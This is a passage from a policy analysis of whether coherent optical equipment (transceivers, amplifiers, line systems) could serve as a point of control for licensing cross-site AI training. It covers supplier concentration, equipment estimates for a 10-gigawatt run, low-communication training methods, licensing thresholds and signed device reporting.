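The main parts of a line system are amplifiers and wavelength-selective switches, which send each wavelength to a chosen fiber where routes meet. Lumentum, Coherent and China's Accelink sell both. Dell'Oro's headline figures don't separate these parts from finished systems, so any count of suppliers is approximate. Even a buyer as large as Ciena often has only one or a few suppliers that can reliably deliver a given component in volume.

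The supply of line systems is highly concentrated when customers buy them separately from transponders. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), a summary of results for the third quarter of 2026, puts the combined share of Ciena and Nokia at over 85%. Dell'Oro Group's own release, *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026* (2026), also names Ciena and Nokia as the leaders.

The top makers of complete systems in 2025 were, in order, Huawei, Ciena, Nokia, ZTE and Cisco. Dell'Oro's August release, which covers the year to June 2026, put Cisco in the top four in place of ZTE, perhaps partly because spending in China fell steeply as the country moved money from telecom networks to computing. The two lists may also cover different products. The earlier one ranked systems and treated pluggable modules separately, while the August list names "Cisco (Acacia)", which suggests that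 it includes modules.

Smaller firms could take some of the business if the leaders refused it. In the first nine months of 2025, 1Finity (part of Japan's Fujitsu), Adtran and Norway's Smartoptics all gained market share, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* post on the third quarter.

Signal Integrity Journal reports that Dell'Oro's 2025 ranking for data center interconnect alone was Ciena, Nokia and Cisco, and that much of the revenue came from North America. Chinese firms are nearly absent from that region. Cignal AI estimates that American networks installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in total. The worldwide ranking therefore overstates how many suppliers an American developer can choose from. The interconnect ranking mostly reflects what American cloud companies buy, so it is a poor guide to who could supply a site in China or the Persian Gulf.

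### How many firms would have to refuse

The table shows how many refusals to sell would remove most of the supply available to a buyer that could not or would not buy from China. In every row, small or new suppliers might fill part of the gap after a few years.

| Layer | Main suppliers and home countries | Latest share or ranking | Refusals needed outside China | Sources that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
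| Coherent DSP design | Marvell, Cisco (Acacia), Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland); NTT (Japan); Huawei (China) | Acacia and Marvell dominant at 400 gigabits; four-way contest at 800 (Cignal AI) | About 5 | Huawei; perhaps Retym (US) |
| Foundries for advanced DSPs | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US) | TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 1 at first, 3 in the longer run | Older processes, including Chinese ones |
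| Lasers and modulators | Lumentum, Coherent (US); several Japanese firms; Nokia for its own use | Most high-end lasers made outside China (Cignal AI) | Uncertain, probably 5 or more | Chinese laser makers |
| Pluggable coherent modules | Marvell, Cisco (Acacia), Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland) | Marvell and Cisco lead (Signal Integrity Journal) | 4 | Module makers that can still obtain a DSP |
| Amplifiers and wavelength-selective switches | Lumentum, Coherent (US); Accelink (China) | No share available | Uncertain | Accelink and smaller firms |
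| Line systems sold separately | Ciena (US); Nokia (Finland) | Over 85% together (IEEE ComSoc) | 2 | Cisco, Adtran, Smartoptics, Chinese makers |
| Complete systems | Huawei, ZTE (China); Ciena, Cisco (US); Nokia (Finland) | Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and ZTE over 80% together (Signal Integrity Journal) | 3 | Huawei, ZTE, FiberHome, smaller Western firms |

The most concentrated market is not necessarily the best place to act. Ciena and Nokia dominate separately sold line systems, but amplifiers are an old and widely understood technology, and links of up to about 75 kilometers can work without them. A developer that lost access to both firms could also lease capacity on a telecom operator's existing line. Coherent transceivers are harder to do without, since every long link needs one at each end.

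### What keeps the field small

Mergers have reduced the number of independent suppliers. Nokia and Infinera each had their own high-end DSP in Gazettabyte's 2023 survey, but Nokia completed its purchase of Infinera on February 28, 2025. Fierce Network's *Dell’Oro* reports a price of $2.3 billion. In the article, Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro calls the purchase a good decision and says the combined company gained two points of market share in 2025. Ciena gained three points that year and Cisco gained one. IEEE ComSoc reports that Ciena's share rose by another four points over the year to September 2026.

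Development costs also favor concentration. Cignal AI says that each new generation of high-performance long-haul modules costs more to develop, while cheaper pluggables take a growing share of the market that would repay the investment. A company that skips a generation will find it hard to return.

Buyers are also slow to change suppliers. Before installing a product at scale, cloud companies test it with their own switches, software and fiber. Equipment makers go through a similar process with a new manufacturer, which can take a long time to get ready for volume production. Converge Digest's *Ciena Reports Strong Q4, Upbeat FY2026 Guidance* reports that three of the four leading cloud companies have chosen Ciena's design for linking AI training clusters. Ciena expects each program to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A rival would have to displace equipment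 that the customer has already tested and planned its network around.

At present, the strongest constraint is a shortage of equipment. In December 2025, Ciena described itself as "essentially sold out", with about $5 billion of unfilled orders. *Ciena电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's June 2026 earnings call by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), reports that the backlog had reached $7.7 billion by the end of Ciena's second fiscal quarter. Ciena's managers said on the call that customers were installing the equipment immediately, not storing it as some had during the pandemic.

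The shortage extends beyond one company. IEEE ComSoc reports that by the third quarter, major vendors were quoting delivery dates as late as 2028. Vendors' revenue from large North American cloud companies rose 75% in a year, and Yu believes growth in sales to cloud providers would have passed 100% if the equipment had been available.

A maker's refusal to sell is more effective during a shortage, because the developer it turns away would have to join the back of another maker's queue. The maker also loses less revenue by refusing, because it can sell the same equipment to someone else, so the industry would resist a government control less than it would in a slump. But suppliers are adding capacity, and a control that relied on long queues would become less effective once deliveries caught up.

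### What lets more suppliers in

Common standards do the most to widen the choice of transceivers. In the older arrangement, one company supplied the transponders at both ends of a route and often everything between them. A customer using modules built to OIF specifications can buy from several firms and replace one without rebuilding the link. Sasai and colleagues ran their DSP's monitoring function on signals from other companies' transceivers at 400 and 800 gigabits per second.

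Standards are also keeping up with new products. OIF released a specification for 1600ZR, which doubles the capacity of each wavelength, on September 9, 2026, according to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a paper on optical chips. Marvell had announced a 1.6-terabit module six months earlier and says the module will work in three sets of industry-standard modes.

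Standard modules make smaller equipment makers less dependent on one chip designer. Cignal AI expects companies such as PacketLight and Smartoptics, which may now use modules based on Acacia's DSPs, to buy from several sources as more become available. These companies give a regulator more sellers to watch, but they add fewer independent sources, because every module they resell still contains a DSP from the same few designers.

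Pluggable modules are taking over routes that once needed a system maker's own transponders. Marvell rates its second-generation 800-gigabit module for 1,000 kilometers at full speed and 3,000 kilometers at half speed. Cignal AI expects the 1.6-terabit long-range DSPs due in 2027 or 2028 to handle all but the most demanding routes. Dell'Oro Group (2026) forecasts that sales of coherent pluggables will grow 27% a year and pass $7 billion by 2030, and that links between AI data centers will drive much of the increase.

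The spread of pluggables gives buyers outside China a choice between Marvell, Cisco, Ciena and Nokia on routes where they might once have been tied to a single system maker. Huawei and ZTE are strong in complete systems but don't appear among the leaders in pluggables. If pluggables keep spreading, more of the world's long links could come to depend on Western DSPs than the ranking of system makers implies.

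Yu told Fierce Network that cloud companies and network operators began buying transponders and line systems separately about a decade ago, partly to avoid being locked in to one supplier. They can now upgrade the transceivers without replacing the amplifiers. The practice has increased competition in transponders, but Ciena and Nokia still take most of the revenue from separately sold line systems, which IEEE ComSoc reports rose nearly 90% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

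Contract manufacturers, which build products to other companies' designs, make it easier for a firm with a good design but no factory to enter the market. Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil do this for the optical industry. But they can't quickly make up for a missing supplier. Fabrinet said in 2026 that shortages were holding its shipments below demand, and Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years to replace the output of the three largest Chinese makers of data center modules. Contract manufacturing also spreads the supply chain over more countries. Ciena, for example, relies on outside manufacturers in Canada, Mexico, Thailand, Vietnam and the United States. A government that wanted to control finished goods would need either cooperation from those countries or legal authority over the company that owns the design.

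The shortage is encouraging buyers to add suppliers. IEEE ComSoc reports that in August 2026 the research firm LightCounting found cloud companies increasing their suppliers of high-speed optical components from two or three to between five and seven. That finding covers optical components generally, though, and coherent transceivers still have fewer than seven established designers outside China.

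Simplified coherent designs for short links may bring in more firms. Cignal AI reports that Innolight, the largest Chinese maker of short-reach modules, says it is taking part in Google's project for a 2.4-terabit "coherent-lite" module. That would give Innolight a place in coherent technology, supported by an American customer. Such modules would not replace the equipment on a route between states, but they could connect neighboring buildings that a site cap treated as separate facilities. A rule that covered only long-range modules would not apply to them.

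### Comparison with AI chips

AI chips depend at several stages on only one to three companies: ASML for lithography machines, TSMC for fabrication and packaging, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The newest coherent DSPs also depend on ASML and TSMC because they use the same advanced processes. But they don't need high-bandwidth memory or the packaging that joins it to a processor, and making them takes far fewer wafers in total than making AI chips. A state that could make only a small number of advanced chips could therefore meet a much larger share of its need for DSPs than for AI processors.

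High-bandwidth memory is the closest comparison for the design of coherent DSPs. Three companies in two countries make the memory, and about five companies in three countries outside China design the DSPs. That is still few enough for governments to deal with each one. The important difference is that Huawei designs its own coherent DSPs and leads the world in revenue from optical transport systems, whereas no Chinese company leads the world market in AI chips or the memory they use. Because of Huawei, supply would not automatically end if every Western designer refused to sell, though its rank alone doesn't establish how much it could make without foreign parts.

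No layer is therefore a global chokepoint the way lithography machines are for AI chips. The coherent DSP comes close for buyers who can't use Chinese equipment, including American developers. Three of the established DSP designers, Marvell, Cisco and Ciena, are based in the United States. To cover the other two, Nokia and NTT, the United States would need cooperation from Finland and Japan or some legal power over the companies.

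A regulator would probably do better to apply the rule to modules and transponders than to the chips alone. Marvell, Cisco, Ciena and Nokia design the DSPs and also sell finished products, and they often deal directly with the cloud company that will use them. They are more likely than a foundry or a laser maker to know which sites a large order is for. The rule would also have to cover DSPs sold to other module makers, since Nokia offers its chips to them and Marvell has many partners. Otherwise, a developer that Marvell refused could buy a module with the same chip from another company.

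## How much equipment cross-site training needs, and whether a license could single it out

A regulator could license coherent equipment for cross-site training only if it could tell those orders from the makers' many other orders. The most obvious clue is an order's size, which depends on how much data the sites exchange and how quickly they need it. Plausible estimates for the same training run differ by a factor of about 2,500.

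### Counting the transceivers for a 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run is detailed enough to estimate the equipment it would need. Its 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the small pieces developers cut text into. The run would take about 100 days and 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, roughly 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Epoch AI treats this as a worst case because the design assumes all the computing power goes into ordinary pretraining on text.

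How often the sites must exchange gradients depends on the batch size, which is the amount of data they process together in one step. A larger batch means fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size extra data hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI estimates that size at about 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from published experiments. At that size, the run would have about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

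The gradient takes up 16 bits per parameter, so in every step each site has to send its neighbor

72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits)

Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each data exchange, about 5% of a step, so that waiting adds at most five days to the run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending the data at 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites takes about 190 milliseconds more, which keeps the exchange within the limit.

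Epoch AI does not count transceivers, but it assumes that each wavelength carries 800 gigabits per second, and each wavelength needs a coherent transceiver at both ends:

6,000,000 gigabits per second ÷ 800 = 7,500 transceivers at each end of a link

7,500 × 2 ends × 23 links = 345,000 transceivers for the ring

These transceivers cover traffic in both directions, since each one both sends and receives. The links would average about 209 kilometers, which is too far for standard 800ZR modules, so the developer would need the longer-range 800G ZR+ type and amplifiers along the way.

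Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. This excludes the transceivers and amplifiers. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast sales of more than 200,000 modules for more than $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the transceivers for the ring would cost about $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's estimate.

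A note to the design estimates that the missing amplifiers would cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million in total. That looks much too low, because with an amplifier site every 80 kilometers, even the higher figure would leave only $80,000 per site to amplify about 120 fiber pairs, or less than $700 a pair. Cignal AI's *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI* (2026), a summary of an industry webinar, forecasts that line systems will take most of the spending on cross-site AI links by 2030, so the amplifiers could easily cost as much as the transceivers. The amplifiers also need room in roadside huts. A Cisco speaker at the webinar said that an older hut, with 3 kilowatts of power, can hold conventional amplifiers for only four or five parallel lines. Cisco is working toward fitting 128 lines in a new 12-kilowatt hut, which would be just enough for Epoch AI's cable.

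Even with $1.7 billion for transceivers and another $1.7 billion for amplifiers, the network would cost less than $4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers would cost about $90 billion and their servers $150 billion. Its conclusion that links are a small part of the total cost therefore still holds after the correction, and a developer that can buy fast links has little reason to economize on them.

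However, the order would be very large for the optical industry. It exceeds Cignal AI's forecast for all 800-gigabit pluggable modules in 2026 by more than 70%, and Optical Connections (2026), a trade magazine, gave a lower projection of just over 100,000 units. Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026* reports that by the first part of the year Cisco's Acacia, the market leader, had shipped a little over 40,000 ports at that speed since the product's launch. For coherent transceivers of every speed, Converge Digest (2024) reported a Dell'Oro forecast of more than five million over five years, or about a million a year. Epoch AI's ring would use a third of that annual output.

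The share will be smaller by the time anyone builds a 10-gigawatt run. IEEE ComSoc reports that shipments of coherent wavelengths rose by nearly 70% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and late that year Cignal AI described 800-gigabit modules as heading toward millions of units. Modules running at 1.6 terabits per second would also halve the number required, to about 172,500, but a maker would still recognize the order as very unusual.

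### Slower exchanges need far less equipment

The alternatives below come from dividing Epoch AI's inputs in other ways, and Epoch AI did not calculate them. They show how much the count depends on the quarter-second limit.

If the sites spread each exchange over the whole 4.8-second step, sending the 1.15 petabits takes only about 240 terabits per second, or 300 transceivers at each end of a link. That is less than twice the capacity of WhiteFiber's existing link in Georgia. But if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take 200 days instead of 100. To keep them working, the developer would have to start each step before the previous step's results arrived, so every update would come a step late. Some overlap is possible without this delay, because the gradients for the model's last layers are ready before the rest. To avoid both late updates and a much longer run, a developer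 would therefore need somewhere between 300 and 7,500 transceivers per end.

If the sites exchanged updates only every 100 steps, the average flow would fall to 2.4 terabits per second, and three transceivers at each end would carry it.

| Exchange | Capacity per link (terabits per second) | Fiber pairs | Transceivers at each end | Transceivers for the ring | Share of Cignal AI's 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
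| Every step, within a quarter of a second | 6,000 | 118 | 7,500 | 345,000 | 173% |
| Every step, spread over the whole step | 240 | 5 | 300 | 13,800 | 7% |
| Every 100 steps, spread over all 100 | 2.4 | 1 | 3 | 138 | 0.07% |

Smaller models also need fewer transceivers. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Epoch AI calculates that its training took about 235,000 steps. If the training ran for 100 days, each step would last about 37 seconds. Without any special training method, two sites could then exchange the full gradient within 5% of each step's time over a link of about 6 terabits per second, which requires eight transceivers at each end. Leading developers now train much larger models, but the example shows that a small link does not prove that two sites are working separately.

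### What low-communication training gives up

Exchanging updates only every 100 steps changes how the model is trained. In DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their total changes and continue from the same updated model. According to Epoch AI's December 2025 review of the field, DiLoCo's developers trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges and lost only a little performance.

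The loss grows with the number of copies, though, because each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of an ordinary run for the same result. On the same curve, Epoch AI's 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation, and two sites only about 1.15 times. These last two figures are rough, since the underlying experiments used models far smaller than 72 trillion parameters. They suggest that a developer evading a site cap by splitting a run between two large sites would need much less extra computation than a developer using dozens of sites.

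Other techniques make each exchange smaller. Sites can round the numbers they send from 16 bits to 8 or even 4, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. Combined with rounding to 4 bits, it reduced the bandwidth requirement about 100-fold. Rounding to 4 bits in the 100-step version of Epoch AI's run would reduce the flow to 0.6 terabits per second, which a single transceiver at each end could carry.

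The largest public tests come from startups that train over the internet. For Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, contributors trained independently for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates rounded to 8 bits. Epoch AI rates the finished model about level with a conventionally trained one from the same period that used a similar amount of computation, so training this way reduced quality only slightly, if at all. At the end of 2025 another startup, Covenant AI, was training a 72-billion-parameter model, but its network had about a three-hundredth of the training speed of a leading AI data center.

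The computation in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough hardware. This doubt does not apply to a large developer trying to get around a site cap, because it would already own the chips and could easily rent links faster than a home internet connection. It is unclear how much the method would lose at the full scale such a developer would need. Epoch AI's review found no run near that scale, and Rahman's simulation doesn't settle the question.

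Companies' purchases are a clue to whether they would rather buy fast links or do more computation. In Epoch AI's example, 80% more computation would mean 80 more days of training or a much larger set of chips, while fast links would add less than 2% to the cost of the project. Cignal AI's *Coherent Pluggable Revenue Approaches $2 Billion in 2025* (2026) says that AI training across sites requires 5 to 20 times the bandwidth of traditional data center interconnect. Cisco's engineers estimate that it generates 14 times as much traffic between sites as a data center's ordinary business generates with the outside world. The Cisco speaker at Cignal AI's webinar said large cloud companies report that distance no longer limits training in which the sites exchange updates at every step. Cisco has an interest in high estimates because it sells the equipment, but customers are ordering it.

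A restriction on coherent equipment would therefore mainly reduce the useful computation developers get from their chips. Developers prefer the fast links, and a developer that couldn't get them would probably lose between a seventh and a half of the value of its chips, depending on how many sites it used.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less exchange

Reinforcement learning reduces how much sites need to communicate. Usually, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt against the others, and the training system adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters, but it requires little communication, because a site that writes them needs a copy of the model and sends back only text and scores.

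In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites that generate attempts often use a copy of the model that is two to five steps old, so they can keep working while a new one is sent. Sending all 72 trillion parameters of Epoch AI's model to a site every ten minutes would require about 1.9 terabits per second, which three transceivers could carry.

Prime Intellect tested the approach with INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed, and the ones that wrote attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from, though the training recipe may have been the cause, rather than the distance between machines. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

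Pretraining across sites still requires heavy data exchange, so a license based on capacity could apply to that stage. It would do little to restrict a developer that pretrained a model at one permitted site and used several others for reinforcement learning.

### What a seller knows about an order

A maker always knows its customer and how many units it is shipping, but whether it knows the route depends on how the customer buys. Cignal AI distinguishes three ways a network operator can get pluggable coherent modules: as part of an optical transport system, from the maker of its routers or switches, or on their own, to plug into another company's equipment. Stand-alone sales reached $1.8 billion in 2025 and, according to Cignal AI's *WDM Pluggable Optics Revenue to Reach $7.5 Billion by 2030* (2026), make up more than 80% of revenue from these modules. Most stand-alone modules go to large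 cloud companies, which often put them in unbranded switches. The seller has no technical need to know which building a module will go in.

Some sellers know much more. On its *CIEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Ciena described its 2025 order to connect regional GPU clusters as a dedicated training project. Ciena was also supplying the line system, and a line system supplier has to know roughly where the system will run, because the amplifiers must suit the length and type of each stretch of fiber. But customers increasingly choose modules and line systems separately, so the company that knows the route may not know how many transceivers will use it.

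The buyer's name can also mislead. Cloud companies often pay a telecom operator to build and run a network for their sole use, and Cignal AI notes that sales figures count these projects as telecom spending even though all the demand comes from the cloud company. A license form would therefore have to list the final user as well as the buyer, and the maker would usually have to rely on the buyer for that information. Modules may also pass from their maker to an equipment company and then to a reseller before reaching an operator. Cignal AI leaves the earlier sales out of its totals to avoid counting a module twice, and a regulator would similarly have to apply the license requirement to the final sale.

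Having few large buyers makes the job easier. Cloud companies account for almost three-quarters of spending on optical equipment in North America, and Cignal AI says that about four of them outspend hundreds of telecom companies. That supports Heim and Pilz's suggestion of going directly to the data center operators.

### How AI links resemble other links

For now, a module's type is a good indication of its purpose. The vast majority of 800ZR and 800G ZR+ modules shipped by September 2026 were for cross-site AI networks, according to Cignal AI. A license requirement for these products in 2026 would therefore have applied mostly to customers building those networks.

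That is unlikely to last. The modules suit any busy route, and Optical Connections reports that telecom operators are also testing and ordering them. Cignal AI expects ordinary users to benefit as AI demand drives down the cost of each bit. Cloud companies first wanted the previous generation, 400ZR, for links within a metropolitan area, and it went on to become the most widely adopted coherent technology so far. A rule written around 800-gigabit modules would gradually come to cover telecom networks in general, and would need rewriting for the 1.6-terabit generation.

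A license could instead define AI links by what they connect. A large AI site has a back-end network, which joins the GPUs to one another, and a front-end network, which handles users' requests, stored data and other ordinary traffic. Cross-site training usually extends the back-end network to another site. An inspector could check which switches a link is plugged into, and thousands of transceivers would be hard to disguise. But a low-communication run could send its few terabits per second over the front-end network, mixed with the other traffic. A single fiber pair carrying 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each has about 20 times the capacity that the 100-step version needs.

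Even a back-end link may not be for training. Perrin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, reports that when a 2026 industry panel discussed what "scale across" means, a Microsoft engineer on the panel included inference (running finished models for users) as well as distributed training. Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta carries several kinds of AI work. If the law concerned only joint training runs, a license for the link would need conditions on its use, and the regulator would need a way to check that they were being met after installation.

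### Equipment already installed, resold or leased

A sales license affects only future sales, and the equipment already installed could support a lot of cross-site training. Lightwave reports that Acacia alone has shipped more than 750,000 coherent ports at 400 gigabits per second, and Acacia's *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module* lists another 100,000 at 1.2 terabits. At 400 gigabits per wavelength, the fastest version of Epoch AI's ring would need 690,000 modules, almost as many as Acacia has shipped at that speed. The version that spreads each exchange over the whole step would need 27,600, under 4% of those shipped, and the 100-step version only 276. Not all of these modules can span a 200-kilometer link, but a cloud company that owned tens of thousands could easily find 276 that can.

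Pluggable modules are also easy to move to another switch, even one from a different maker. As cloud companies upgrade to 800 gigabits, they will have many working 400-gigabit modules to spare. There seem to be no public figures on the second-hand trade. A sales license could require the first buyer to report transfers, as some export licenses do, but the regulator would have to rely on that buyer's honesty. The condition also could not apply to modules sold before the rule took effect.

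Cignal AI expects most spending on cross-site AI links to lie ahead, with about $9 billion spent in 2030. It expects these links to overtake ordinary data center interconnect in total bandwidth only in late 2027 or early 2028. A sales license introduced soon would therefore cover most of the equipment for the largest links, and each year of delay would add to the stock of unlicensed equipment. But the existing stock is more than enough for low-communication training.

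A developer can also lease individual wavelengths from a telecom operator instead of buying equipment. Three 800-gigabit wavelengths would carry the 100-step version of Epoch AI's run between two sites. The operator would own the transceivers, perhaps bought as part of a large order for its general network, and the AI developer would not appear in any purchase record. Cloud companies now also lease entire line systems as a service. To cover these arrangements, a license requirement for sales would have to extend to leases and services, and it would then apply to many telecom companies that have little to do with AI.

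### Setting a threshold

The main design choice is how much capacity between two sites should require a license. Nobody has published an estimate of the workload for such a licensing system, but forecasts of module sales put an upper limit on it.

A link that met a threshold of 100 terabits per second would need at least 125 transceivers at each end, or 250 in all. If all 200,000 transceivers in Cignal AI's forecast went into links of exactly that size, there would be 800 such links in 2026. The true number would be far lower, because the largest links use thousands of transceivers and many transceivers go to small links. Operators could also apply once for a whole network, in which case Epoch AI's 23 links would need only one application. A small office could handle that workload, and its reviews might not delay construction, since line-system components already take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

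This threshold would cover WhiteFiber's link and every version of Epoch AI's run that exchanges gradients at each step. To include the 100-step version, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 2 terabits per second, or three transceivers at each end. Counting only 800-gigabit modules, the ceiling for 2026 would then be about 33,000 links. If sales reached two million modules a year, the ceiling would rise to more than 300,000. Most applicants would be running ordinary cloud and telecom traffic, and nothing in their orders would distinguish them from a developer using DiLoCo.

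Limiting the rule to links between large AI sites would remove most of these applications, but the regulator would first need a list of the sites. With that list, it could license the use of links instead of their sale and put the duty on the sites' operators. Each operator would declare the total capacity between its sites, whether old or new, owned or leased. Buyers could not avoid the rule by splitting an order among several makers, as they could with a sales license that counted each maker's deliveries separately. The makers' records would help the regulator find links that an operator had left out.

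For a domestic site cap, a use license with a high threshold is the more workable design. Two sites joined by 100 terabits per second or more would count as one facility unless the operator could show that they aren't used together for training. Operators of some large links for inference or backup would also have to explain them. The regulator could tell almost nothing about the purpose of a link of two or three terabits per second, so below the threshold it would need to ask about the training runs themselves, using records of what the chips did.

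## Whether the equipment could report on its own use

If operators had to declare the links between their sites, the regulator would need a way to check the declarations. Coherent transceivers and line systems already produce much of the necessary data, but it currently goes to the network's operator, who has a reason to hide a link.

### What the equipment measures and where the readings go

A pluggable coherent module keeps its readings in registers, which are small numbered slots of memory. OIF's *CMIS* (2025) explains how the host, the switch or router that holds the module, accesses them over a two-wire connection that the host controls. The host can use this connection to read the module's maker, part number and serial number, set its wavelength and power, and load new firmware, the software that runs inside the module. The module can raise an alarm on a separate pin, but otherwise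 it only responds to the host's requests.

OIF's *Implementation Agreement for Coherent CMIS* (2025) lists the readings specific to coherent modules, including the power of the light sent and received, the signal-to-noise ratio, and how fast the polarization is changing. The module refreshes these every second. It also reports chromatic dispersion. Ordinary fiber adds about 17 picoseconds per nanometer for each kilometer, so WhiteFiber's 83-kilometer link in Georgia should give a reading of about 1,400, while a 2-kilometer campus link would give about 34. Even a crude measurement would distinguish the two links. However, the standard makes all these readings optional, and none of them identifies the module at the other end.

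Many line systems have their own source of data, a supervisory channel that passes management data between sites on an extra wavelength outside the band that carries traffic. On an older Cisco system, this channel connects every node on the route. Tejas Networks' *OSCF-S and OSCF-D* describes filters that take the channel out of the fiber before each amplifier and put it back afterwards. Operators use the channel for tasks such as detecting fiber cuts.

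Line systems can also monitor the light. ITU (2016) lists activating new channels among the tasks this monitoring supports. The operator of a line system can therefore count the wavelengths on a route even when someone else owns the transceivers. That would help a regulator when links are leased.

Both kinds of data usually end up in the operator's network controller, the software that configures and monitors the whole network. A controller often can't see everything in a module, because the host's software may support only some of the module's functions. *A YANG Data Model for CMIS Access and Control* (Homma, Irino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for an outside controller to reach the registers through the host. In one of its examples, a telecom operator manages a transceiver plugged into a customer's router, because a wrong setting there could disturb other wavelengths on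 the operator's fiber. By default, the outside controller can read the registers but can't change them.

A regulator could use a similar arrangement to read modules it doesn't own. But the draft proposal assumes that the host's owner trusts whoever is reading them, and it lets the owner withdraw access at any time.

### Capacity that customers unlock with a license

Equipment makers have sold capacity through software for more than a decade. Converge Digest's *Infinera's Instant Bandwidth Provisions Capacity in 100G Chunks* (2012) describes line cards that could carry 500 gigabits per second but shipped with only 100 enabled. Customers could unlock the rest through software, 100 gigabits at a time. Infinera (2017) reports that it added time-limited licenses in 2015 and later let customers move licenses around their networks. By 2017, Infinera had more than 70 customers using Instant Bandwidth,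 including over 60% of its data center interconnect customers.

The practice survived Nokia's purchase of Infinera. Nokia's *1830 Express Transport Cross-Connect (XTC)* still offers Instant Bandwidth, but it sends 200 gigabits per second per wavelength, a quarter of the rate of the modules now going into AI links. This doesn't show that Nokia locks capacity on its newest equipment.

Cisco's licensing system also collects reports. Cisco's *Understanding Smart Licensing* describes a device that contacts the company to request licenses. According to Cisco, its devices record license use with timestamps and report once a year if nothing relevant changes. The setup instructions for Cisco's NCS 1014 optical system include an offline licensing mode, so a network with no outside connection is not necessarily exempt from reporting.

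A government could build on this by forbidding makers to unlock a large link until the operator had a permit. A time-limited license would then enforce the permit's expiry date. However, the commercial licensing systems were built to collect payment from customers who mostly want to stay on good terms with their supplier. An operator hiding a training run would have a stronger motive to bypass the licensing controls. Automatic expiry is also risky because a fault in the license server, or an attack on it, could cut off ordinary traffic. Reporting carries less risk because the link keeps working if the report fails.

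### How a reporting scheme could work

Nobody seems to have published a reporting scheme for coherent equipment, but most of the parts exist in other products.

The scheme would start by giving each module an identity that is hard to copy. A serial number is only text in a register, so the module would also hold a private key, which is a secret number for signing messages. A certificate would tie that key to the serial number. Some network cards already work this way. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a card that signs measurements of its own firmware so that another computer can check whether the firmware is an approved version.

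Who issues the certificate affects how far a regulator can trust it. The Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data center hardware, describes operators issuing identity certificates for devices they own. This lets an operator check equipment from many makers in the same way, but a regulator would have to rely on the company it was checking. To avoid this, the certificate would have to come from the maker or the regulator.

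Each module would then regularly sign a short statement, perhaps once a day, giving the time, the data rate, the dispersion, and whether the laser was on. The statement would also include a new number from the regulator, so that nobody could reuse an old one. Homma and colleagues warn that frequent requests can overload the connection between host and module, but a daily statement would hardly burden it. If each statement were one kilobyte, all 345,000 transceivers in the fastest version of Epoch AI's ring would together produce only 345 megabytes a day.

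The statement also has to identify the module at the far end. Two modules could exchange certificates over the fiber, using a small part of the signal reserved for management. Nokia advertises such communication channels in its ICE-X pluggables, along with "topology awareness", which lets an operator set up remote modules from a central one. This suggests that the exchange is practical, although Nokia built the feature for convenience, not to provide evidence. On very long routes, the far end may be a regenerator in a roadside building, and the regulator would have to reconstruct the link from several stretches.

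A registry would match the statements with the maker's sales records and the operator's list of where it installed each module. On WhiteFiber's link, 340 modules would form 170 pairs of 800 gigabits per second each, for a total of 136 terabits per second, above the 100-terabit threshold for treating the two sites as one. A module can't measure where it is, so the registry would still rely on the operator for the location. The dispersion reading would show whether the stated distance was plausible. Homma and colleagues also mention modules that measure signal delay precisely, which would be a better check on distance.

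Finally, an inspector would compare the registry with the equipment. A random sample would be enough for most of this. If 300 modules chosen at random from the registry all match their entries, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong, however large the registry is. But sampling from the registry can't reveal a module that was never in it, so the inspector would also have to trace each fiber cable leaving the building to the equipment it serves.

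With all this in place, a regulator would know which sites were joined, at what capacity and since when, but not how much traffic the links carried or what it was for. A coherent transceiver sends symbols at its full rate whether or not the switch has data to send, so a busy link and an idle one look the same in the module's statement. The reports could also include the switch's data counts, but these would not distinguish training from a large backup. Low-communication training would be even harder to identify.

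### Modules without a management connection

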